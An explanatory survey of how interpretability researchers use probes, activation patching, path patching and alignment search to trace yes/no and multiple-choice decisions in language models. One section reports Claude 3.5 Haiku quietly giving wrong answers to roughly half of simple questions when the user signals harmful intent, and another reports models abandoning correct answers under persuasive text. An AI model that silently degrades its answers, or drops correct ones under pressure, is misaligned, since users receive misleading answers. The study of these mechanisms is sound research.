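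Goel and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the right feature's rank was 0.457 when Opus was given only the texts that activate each feature most. The rank improved to 0.381 when Opus was also given the later features that each feature connects to, and to 0.355 when it was given the words each feature favours as well. In this small test, the texts that activate a feature were a poor guide to its effect, and its connections were a somewhat better guide.

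### A record of the decision

A probe can also find the answer in a model's states because the model has already decided. Once Qwen3-4B has written "parity = odd", attention heads can copy "odd" from the text to every later position, and a probe will probably find "no" at many of them. Most of those states may play no part in producing the verdict. Han and colleagues saw a related effect in Qwen3-8B. On questions with probe readings both before and after the model first mentioned its final answer, the probe's accuracy was 73.1% before the mention and 90.0% after it.

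Something similar may happen between layers. In one of the speech models, Peng and Nuchged repeated their swap of outside directions at eight depths. The swap had almost no effect on which emotion the model named at layer 16, its largest effect at layer 20, and a smaller one closer to the output, while the effect of swapping the answer-word directions kept growing. Perhaps the model moves the useful part of the information into the answer-word directions partway through, and a probe can still find the rest. Peng and Nuchged established this pattern for only one model on one set of recordings.

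This problem remains even when the answer can be read early. A state that contains "no" well before the model's commitment time may still be a side effect of an earlier computation that reaches the verdict without using that state.

### The path to the state

Suppose a researcher found a state that controls the verdict, so that changing it from "no" to "yes" always flips the answer. This would show how the model uses the state, but not how the model arrived at it. In the parity task, a state that holds only "odd" or "even" is the same whether the model added the numbers or counted the odd ones, so probing or steering that state can't distinguish the two methods.

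Telling them apart requires changing a value inside the model before it reaches the verdict, which activation patching does. Changing the model's internal value for the total from 19 to 18, while leaving the four input numbers alone, should flip the verdict if the model uses the total but make no difference if it counts odd numbers.

The successful steering experiments do not show how the model reached its answer. Cox and colleagues found a direction that influences the answer, but not which words in the question or which attention heads produce it. Goel and colleagues traced their features forward to later ones, but not back to their causes. Han and colleagues swapped a whole state, which changes everything at that position at once, so their experiment does not isolate which part of the state matters. Zhang and colleagues say that a stronger causal account of their own task would require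 systematically patching or switching off parts of the model at many points in the response, especially before and after the commitment time, while checking that the response keeps its format.

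## How does activation patching test what an answer depends on?

Activation patching replaces an activation from a model's run on one prompt with its value from a run on another prompt and measures how the output changes. Patching inserts a value that the model computed on a real prompt, whereas steering may push the model into a state it never reaches by itself. Because the two prompts differ in one known respect, the researcher knows what kind of information the swap can change.

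### One patch, step by step

Take the parity task again. The clean prompt has the numbers 3, 5, 4 and 7, and the corrupted prompt has a 6 in place of the 7. Each includes the correct written response as far as "Verdict:", so the next token is the answer, "no" for the clean prompt and "yes" for the corrupted one. Both texts need the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the experiment into three runs:

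1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value.

In the third run, the model computes the same values as in the second until it reaches the overwritten component. Later heads and MLP layers then compute from the altered residual stream, so the change can spread through them to the answer.

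Let m be the score for "no" minus the score for "yes". Suppose m is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and that overwriting one attention head raises it from −2 to 1. The patch has then restored this share of the difference:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 60%

0% would mean the patch changed nothing, and 100% would mean it fully restored the clean preference. Here the model also switches its answer to "no", even though the prompt still gives the total as 18.

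The researcher repeats this for every component of interest and averages the results over many prompt pairs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to single heads and MLP layers. Each patch needs its own forward pass, so testing every head of Qwen3-4B takes more than a thousand passes per prompt pair. Researchers often use faster gradient-based approximations for this reason.

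In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to a yes-or-no decision much like the parity verdict. They asked Qwen2.5-3B questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and made each corrupted prompt by swapping the two numbers. Patching at the first digit of each number had a measurable effect. At the last position, where the model answers, the attention block in layer 24 stood out, as did heads 5 and 7 within it. The pattern was similar for numbers with two, four and eight digits.

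### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Putting clean values into a corrupted run is called denoising. Noising goes the other way and puts corrupted values into a clean run. For a component A, the two effects are:

denoising effect = m(corrupted run with A from clean) − m(corrupted run)

noising effect = m(clean run) − m(clean run with A from corrupted)

Dividing either effect by m(clean run) − m(corrupted run) turns it into a share of that difference. In the example, the denoising effect of the head is 1 − (−2) = 3, or 60%. If noising the same head lowers m only from 3 to 2, its noising effect is 1, or 20%. The head can restore most of the preference, but the clean run hardly depends on it, perhaps because another head carries the same information.

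Denoising tests sufficiency by checking whether a component's clean value restores the answer in a run on the corrupted prompt. Noising tests necessity by corrupting only that component in a clean run and checking whether the answer survives. Sufficiency here is relative to the pair of prompts. A component that tracks the template behaves the same way in both runs, so it still contributes during denoising, and the test does not reveal that the answer needs it.

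Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show how noising and denoising can give different results. In the first, a later component needs correct input from both A and B. Noising A alone breaks the answer, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. In the second, correct input from either A or B is enough. Denoising A alone restores the answer, but noising A alone doesn't change it, because B still provides correct input. The earlier example of a model with two routes to the parity verdict is a circuit of the second kind. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found that noising scores can even rank backup heads above the heads they stand in for.

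A successful denoising patch can also hide earlier steps. In another invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". With two random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds both the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's saved value already includes the information the head copied.

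### The choice of corrupted prompt

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if one prompt is about which country Angela Merkel leads and the other is about which country Joe Biden leads, patching finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses components that establish that the answer should be a country, because they are equally necessary for both prompts.

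The two prompts in the parity pair above differ in an input number, a partial sum, the total and the written word "odd" or "even". A second corrupted prompt could change only "odd" to "even" and leave the total at 19. Patching between this prompt and the clean one would isolate components that take the verdict from the written word, although the contradictory text might make the model behave unusually.

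The same choice changed which heads Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", single-head patching missed most of the three name mover heads, which copy the answer from earlier in the sentence. When they replaced the names in the opening clause, almost every variant of the method found all three. Changing the second "John" mainly alters which person is the right answer, while replacing the opening names alters the words that the name movers copy.

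The direction of patching also matters more when the prompts differ more. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked attention heads by their noising effects and again by their denoising effects. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the Mary-and-John task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for unrelated names fell to 0.15. The noising and denoising effects differ because components interact, so each one's effect depends on the state of the others. A ranking of heads from one direction and one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another direction or set of prompts.

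### Noise, zeros and averages

Some studies overwrite activations with zeros, averages or random noise instead of values from a second prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that methods vary greatly, with no consensus on which is best. Zeroing a component removes everything it carries, including information unrelated to the decision, and zero has no special meaning for most activations. An average over many prompts is somewhat less arbitrary, but it can still put the model in a state that no real prompt produces.

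Zhang and Nanda compared swapping words with adding random noise to their embeddings. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise made the middle MLP layers look more important than word swaps did, with a peak around layer 16 that was two to five times as high. They had patched five neighbouring layers at a time, which can also exaggerate a peak. In one comparison, patching five layers together had 1.75 times the summed effect of patching each one separately.

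On the Mary-and-John task, adding noise and swapping names identified different heads. Noise probably disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name 58% of their attention on average. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but with noise the two names received similar shares, 26% and 21%. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This fully recovered the logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. They recommend swaps wherever suitable words exist.

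### The choice of metric

Equal increases in an answer's logit change the logit difference by the same amount, but they can change the answer's probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since it gives full credit to whichever component happens to change the model's answer and none to others that contribute as much.

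Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. After the name swap, the average probability of the original right name was only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda found two harmful heads using the logit difference, but only one of them using probability.

The logit difference also has a weakness. It rises both when a patch supports the clean answer and when it only weakens the corrupted one, as Nanda describes in *How to Think About Activation Patching* (2023). In the parity example, a patch that left the model unable to choose would move m from −2 to 0 and score 2/5, or 40%. The head that scored 60% did more than this, but much of its score could still come from weakening "yes". Examining the logits for "yes" and "no" separately distinguishes the two effects.

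### From components to connections

When a patch changes the parity verdict, the component may have affected the final scores directly or through later components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that give identical results in ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the answer only through component B. In the other, A affects the answer directly, and B receives A's output and strengthens or weakens the effect. Path patching distinguishes the two arrangements by changing the output that reaches one chosen target from A, while every other component still receives A's old output. If changing only the connection from A to the answer has no effect, A works through B.

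Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in their study of the Mary-and-John task, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. Their method copies shared parts of the computation until each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that add their outputs to a running stream, the output is:

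f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In a normal run, all four copies of x are the same. To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, the researcher changes only x₃. Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ triples its own, with x = 1 for the clean input and 0 for the corrupted one. The clean output is 12. Setting x₃ to 0 lowers it to 6, so the path through both layers contributes 6. Setting x₁ to 0 instead lowers it to 10, so f₀ contributes 2 directly. Patching f₀ as a whole would show only the combined effect of 8. Real layers are more complex, and their separate contributions need not add up to the combined effect.

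Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to check a well-known explanation of how models repeat text. After "I missed you so bad I missed you so", a model tends to predict "bad". In the simplest account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later induction head finds the token marked with "so" and copies it. They tested this in a small two-layer model by replacing the input to every path into the induction heads that the account left out with unrelated text. They scored the account on a scale where 0% is no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% means matching the model's prediction loss on every token. The explanation was broadly right but missed much of what the induction heads were using. The simple account scored 28.2%, and adding paths through other first-layer heads that process the same tokens raised the score to 48.6%.

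For the number comparisons, Bhardia and colleagues patched the connections from every head to heads 5 and 7 in layer 24. The strongest connections came from head 12 in layer 20, with effects of 0.14 for the connection to head 5 and 0.10 for the connection to head 7. Ordinary patching had shown that the two later heads mattered, and patching the connections identified a likely source of their input.

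### Testing what a state represents

An interchange intervention uses the same kind of swap to test a hypothesis about what an activation represents. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small program. For the parity task, the program might compute the total, set a variable called "current verdict" to "no" if the total is odd and "yes" if it is even, and output that variable. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* formalizes this kind of program as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention fixes a variable's value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

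The test uses a base prompt and a source prompt. The researcher runs the program on the base prompt but sets "current verdict" to its value from the source prompt. They then run the language model on the base prompt and replace the activation that is thought to hold this variable with the one from the source prompt. If the outputs match for every pair of prompts, the program is a causal abstraction of the model, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it. The share of swaps with matching outputs is the interchange intervention accuracy. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the program and the model.

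A good test of whether a state holds the "current verdict" needs some pairs with different verdicts and some with the same verdict. Swapping the state between totals of 19 and 18 should flip the answer, while swapping it between 19 and 21 should leave the answer unchanged. If the state also carried the size of the total, the second swap might disturb other parts of the response. Even a perfect score would show only where the model holds the verdict, not how it computed it.

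Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, showed that such a swap can transfer one part of a task without the rest. They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories followed by questions, and replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a different story and question. Before layer 13, the swap made no difference. After layer 27, the model gave the other prompt's answer, as if the swap had copied it. Around layers 15 and 16, the model answered the other prompt's question using the original story, as accurately as it normally answered questions. The state at those layers seems to represent the question but not yet the answer. A similar pattern appeared in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task.

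### Searching for a direction

A whole stream or head usually carries several things at once. Distributed alignment search looks for a smaller part that carries only the variable of interest. In the simplest case, this is a single direction v of length 1, and the swap changes the state h only along it:

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The search starts with an arbitrary v and adjusts it by gradient descent until the swaps produce the outputs the program predicts. The model's parameters stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in transformed coordinates. A later version of the search, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions the variable needs.

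The paper that introduced the search, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), found perfect matches for two variables: whether inputs were equal and whether one word entailed another. But closer study showed that the entailment representation broke down into representations of the individual words. A subspace can therefore behave like the proposed variable while representing the information needed to compute it. The definition also needs limits on how the program's variables map onto the network, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that a highly entangled mapping may give little insight.

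### Can a patch create the pathway it finds?

Distributed alignment search trains a direction to affect the model's output, whereas a probe's direction may have no effect on it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that the trained direction can affect the output by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit follows the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output. Patching from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3,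 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the patch had replaced the number in the third unit, but that unit is unchanged. The patch instead used the difference between the two inputs in the first unit to change the second, which affects the output.

MLP layers offer many ways for this to happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on anything later. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the layer-8 MLP in the Mary-and-John task. Makelov and colleagues searched this MLP for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name and, for comparison, also searched the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference and the share of answers that switched to the wrong name. A fall above 100% means the model preferred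 the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned stream direction, part unread by name movers removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

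Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective MLP direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the search can succeed even when the layer has learned nothing about the task.

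Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They tested the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the genuine one, by removing the disconnected part of its direction. This direction also has a disconnected part because some combined changes to the second and third units cancel out. Without that part, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the unit that stores the number.

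Wu and colleagues also read the 4.2% in the table as a failure to find anything, since their own work often reaches much higher accuracies, including about 85% in one study of the Alpaca model. They warn that the logit measure can mislead, because reducing a model's probability for an answer from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50% even though no answers change. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same behavior, so one that consistently supplies half of the shift matters even if it can't change an answer alone.

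The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues reproduced an accuracy of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Their counterexample weakens the test of removing the disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the copying network depend on the choice of coordinates. But the comparison with the whole MLP does not rely on that test, so it is still evidence against the MLP direction. For a direction that supposedly carries "current verdict", it would be sensible to report the accuracy on new prompts, patch the whole component as well, and find the earlier components that write to the direction.

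### A map of influence

Patching one component at a time at each position produces a map of numbers that show how much the answer depends on each component and position for the chosen prompts. The map may miss components that matter. In the Mary-and-John task, all the heads that Zhang and Nanda detected belonged to the known circuit, but the two researchers missed many of its other heads. They concluded that finding the rest required path patching and extensive manual inspection.

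*Weight Patching* (2026) describes activation patching as finding where information becomes causally effective during a run, though the parameters that produce that information may be elsewhere. In the parity task, a sweep might highlight an MLP layer at the total and a head at the verdict. The MLP might compute whether 19 is odd or only pass on the last digit, and the head might read the MLP's result or copy the written word "odd". To identify the mechanism, a researcher has to work out what each component reads and writes, establish which components feed which, and test whether they produce the verdict together.

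## What do the decision circuits mapped so far look like?

Wang and colleagues traced one decision, GPT-2 small's choice between "Mary" and "John", from the names in the sentence to the final scores. Later studies have examined larger models and broader tasks, but they usually trace less of the computation.

Their circuit consists of attention heads. Each head compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector from each position it can attend to, and gives more attention to positions whose keys match the query better. It then copies information from the value vectors at those positions. Other components can therefore change where a head attends by changing its query or keys, or change what it copies by changing the values.

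### From a repeated name to an answer

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". One way to get it is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

The circuit starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads, which normally help the model continue repeated text, provide the same signal indirectly. Previous token heads mark "went" as following the first "John", and the induction heads match the second "John" to that mark.

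At the last token, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend mainly to the second "John" and pass on the name and the position of its first appearance. Both signals enter the queries of the name mover heads and turn those heads' attention away from "John". The position matters more. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

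With "John" suppressed, three name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed the states of many names through each head's weights. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which may keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

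When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. They guessed that the backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups and uses 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Despite its faithfulness of 87%, it did not pass the researchers' own completeness test. Switching off random sets of heads, or whole groups, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But a greedy search, which added one head at a time to maximize the difference between the two, found sets that produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret most of them.

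A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it would have looked like the better explanation on faithfulness alone. But knocking out random sets of heads or whole groups of them showed that it was incomplete.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which ran normally in all these experiments. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on processing that the circuit does not describe.

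Still, the circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

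### Choosing an option and giving its letter

Multiple-choice questions are closer to a plain decision because the prompt lists every possible answer. After picking an option, the model has the added step of giving the letter beside it.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, gives the letter of its answer to a multiple-choice question. This step was hard for a version with 7 billion parameters. It got 32% of MMLU questions right when the researchers compared its scores for the answer texts, but 26% when they compared its scores for the letters, and guessing would get 25%. The large model got 68% right using letters.

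On multiple-choice questions from six topics that Chinchilla handles well, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers together provided 80% of the direct support for the right letter. Patching in the outputs of all 45 components from another question made the model give that question's answer, with most of its normal accuracy.

Correct letter heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's score. But each letter comes before its option's text, and tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the state at "B" can't contain anything about option B's text. It could at most reflect the options before it.

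Path patching traced the missing information to content gatherers, heads that attend from the last token to the end of the correct option's text and feed into the queries of the correct letter heads. The clearest example, head 18 in layer 24, has little direct effect on the output but a large total effect, mostly through the correct letter heads.

Some of the other heads attend to all four letters about equally, and some nearly always attend to the same one. Most of the 13 MLP layers mainly support one or two letters. None of these components could choose the right option alone, but several together might.

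Lieberum and colleagues then asked what makes a correct letter head attend to a particular letter, such as "C". They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance, and suspected that these dimensions encode places in a list, such as "third item". But when they replaced A to D with random letters, patching the compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts the answer. The three dimensions seem to encode both general list order and something specific to the usual letters.

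Some results remained puzzling. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and when B was the right answer, almost every component Lieberum and colleagues patched seemed to work against that answer. More importantly, the circuit begins only once the content gatherers attend to the right option. The study deliberately left out how the model's knowledge of the subject leads to that option, so it explains how Chinchilla outputs a choice more than how it makes one.

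*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found similar stages in smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B). The researchers moved the right option to a different letter and patched the last token's state from one version of the question into the other. In Olmo 7B, the patch first changed the answer decisively at layer 24, and a single head in that layer accounted for the effect. Heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 then raised the chosen letter above the others, while the MLP layers raised all four letters together. Layer 24 was just as important for copying a colour from the prompt as for harder commonsense questions, so its head probably passes on the choice regardless of how the model made it.

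When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct letter only at layer 29. Layer 29 also stood out when the researchers patched between prompts with letter labels and prompts with number labels, keeping the correct option in the same position. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the correct option's position in the list and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

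Both studies focused on the last token, where the model gives its answer. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) argue in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that this can miss an earlier choice. Their probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B could identify the winning option right after the last option, before the model reached "Answer:". When the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, the probes could still read the winner's position from this early state, but could read its letter only near the answer. Patching along probe directions also supported this order, so the heads at the last token may be retrieving a choice the model made while reading the options.

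Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced the path further back for a more specific event, when a model abandons a right answer after reading a persuasive passage. They took questions where the passage had changed the answer and restored one component at a time to the value it had without the passage. In each of four model families, restoring a few attention heads in the middle layers had most of the effect. In Llama-3, the output of the most important head fell into four clusters, one for each answer option. When persuasion worked, the output jumped from one cluster to another instead of drifting between them.

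These heads copy whichever option they attend to. Earlier heads read keywords in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, and change the options' states along a single direction that attracts the later heads' attention. In Chinchilla, the known signal for the right letter arrives through the query, but persuasion works through the keys. This pathway explains how the passage overrides an answer, but not how the model gets the answer right without the passage.

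### When the user intends harm

Attention also explains some wrong answers that no one in the prompt argued for. In a preliminary study from November 2025, Goel and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they began each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, still scored 100%.

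To test whether the statement had changed which option the model represents as true, the researchers measured a feature that is normally active on correct answers. The feature became weaker overall but was still stronger on the right option in about 93% of cases.

The heads that normally select the answer often attended more to the wrong option, so the problem arose before or within those heads. If a later layer had instead reversed a correct choice, the heads would still have attended to the right option.

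The researchers then examined how features interact in these heads. A head's attention score for a position measures how well a query matches a key, so it can be split into contributions from pairs of query and key features. Normally, a query feature representing the need for a multiple-choice answer matches the "correct answer" feature in the key and raises the right option's score. Under harm pressure, this interaction continues, but a second one competes with it. The query also contains a "refuse-and-redirect" feature, which is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. This feature interacts negatively with "harm detection" features in the keys, which lowers attention to the positions where they appear.

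Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal interaction adds 3 to the right option's score and 1 to the wrong one's. Between these two positions, the right option gets 88% of the attention. If the competing interaction subtracts 4 from the right option's score and 1 from the wrong one's, the scores become −1 and 0, and the right option's share falls to 27%. The head then mostly copies the wrong answer, even though the "correct answer" feature still favours the right one.

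In one standard answer-selection head, the negative interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The "refuse-and-redirect" and "correct answer" features did not interact significantly. Suppressing the "refuse-and-redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. An accuracy close to 50% also fits disrupted attention, because a model that identified the right option and then systematically avoided it would score much lower.

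The "harm detection" side is less clear. Suppressing the identified feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Several features may detect harm, so suppressing one may not be enough. Part of the interaction also came from parts of the activations that the features do not capture. Goel and colleagues found related interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, but did not establish which training examples produced the mechanism.

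### From a question to a rule and a fact

To solve a logic problem, a model must combine statements before it can copy anything. Suppose the rules are "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", and the facts are that P is true, Q is false and S is true. The question is whether R is true. *A Implies B* (2024) examined problems like this in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. Solved examples in the prompt led the models to write a short proof, so the correct first token here is "P", as in "P is true". For the corrupted prompt, the researchers asked about T instead, which changes the correct first token to "S".

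In Gemma-2-9B, four groups of heads produce this token:

1. At "R" in the question, rule-locating heads attend to the "R" at the end of the relevant rule. The clearest of them gives it more than 85% of its attention.
2. Rule-moving heads carry this information to the colon where the answer begins.
3. At the colon, fact-processing heads attend to the sentence saying that P is true.
4. Decision heads attend to the "P" in that sentence, with about 80% of the main head's attention within the problem itself, and the model writes "P".

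The researchers checked these roles by changing other parts of the prompt. Swapping the order of the two rules leaves the answer unchanged but moves the relevant rule. When they patched in only the rules section's keys from the swapped prompt, the rule-locating heads had the strongest effect. Changing the facts affected the fact-processing heads most.

The circuit has 13 of the model's 672 heads. With every other head fixed at its activations from the corrupted prompt, the circuit kept 94% of the normal logit difference, where 0% means no preference between the two answers and −100% means a full preference for the corrupted prompt's answer. The figure fell to −111% without the decision heads, −97% without the rule-locating heads, and −40% without the rule-moving heads. Without the fact-processing heads it was 17%, so the circuit still slightly favoured the right answer.

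*A Implies B* calls this reasoning lazy because the circuit becomes active mainly after the question. The main experiment is not a strong test of this claim. Its two prompts are identical until the variable in the question, so patching between them can't detect any computation the model does while reading the rules and facts.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B have the same four groups of heads, but in Gemma-2-27B some fact-processing heads affect the output directly, without the decision heads. Gemma-2-27B also has heads that attend to "and" and "or", which it needed because the researchers tested it on both kinds of problem. They tested the two smaller models only on "or" problems, where Gemma-2-9B got about 83% right and Mistral-7B about 70%. Three-layer models trained only on these problems solved nearly all of them, but their steps were not as clearly separated.

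### How the circuits compare

| Circuit | Model | Choice | Units | Evidence of necessity | Evidence of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 117 million parameters | Two names, 15 sentence templates | 26 heads | Every head matters once certain others are off | Keeps 87% of the logit difference |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Four letters, six MMLU topics | 45 output heads and MLP layers | Relied on denoising, which does not test it | Patching all 45 transfers the answer with most of the accuracy |
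| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Three models, 1.5 to 8 billion | Four letters, three datasets | Layers and heads | Relied on swaps between questions | In Olmo 7B, one layer's state transfers the answer |
| Goel and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not public | Two options, 129 questions | Pairs of features within heads | Suppressing one feature restores 93% accuracy | Strengthening "harm detection" on the wrong option restores 81% |
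| *A Implies B* | Gemma-2-9B | First token of a proof, one template | 13 heads | Removing any group destroys most of the preference | Keeps 94% of the logit difference |

The percentages are not directly comparable. For the names and logic circuits, they are shares of a logit difference, but the names study replaced the heads outside the circuit with average activations, while the logic study used activations from a corrupted prompt. The harm-pressure figures are shares of questions answered correctly after steering. The main experiments on the larger models also did not include a greedy search like the one that exposed gaps in the names circuit, so their higher scores don't show that their circuits are more complete.

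The circuits explain less of the decision as the tasks become broader. In GPT-2 small, the circuit covers the path from the repeated name to the output. The Chinchilla circuit works across several subjects because it starts after the model has found the right option, and the subjects differ mainly in how the model finds it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the known mechanism explains why the heads attend less to a right answer, but not how the model identified it as right.

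The circuits mapped so far all end in much the same way, with a few attention heads attending to something in the prompt and passing it on. This may partly reflect the choice of tasks. The answers "Mary", the letter "B" and the variable "P" all appear in the prompt and can be copied from it. Copying suits attention heads, which may explain why MLP layers seem to matter so little.

Bhardia and colleagues studied number comparisons, which are different because a prompt such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" contains neither "Yes" nor "No". In Qwen2.5-3B, they found two heads in layer 24 that feed different neurons in later MLP layers. Head 5 is the main input to a neuron that raises "Yes", and head 7 is the main input to one that raises "No". The other Qwen models they tested have a similar structure, with one or two heads that write the result of the comparison.

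In those models, the two main directions of variation in the stream separate "Yes" prompts from "No" prompts only after these heads. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the heads produce the signal rather than amplify an existing one. The evidence is suggestive, but a weaker signal could already be present in other directions.

Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answer at least 98% of the comparisons correctly, but the relevant information appears earlier and is spread over more components than in the Qwen models. So a circuit found in one model may not exist in another that gives the same answers, even though Gemma-2-9B resembles Mistral-7B on logic problems.

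## How can a computer search for the circuit?

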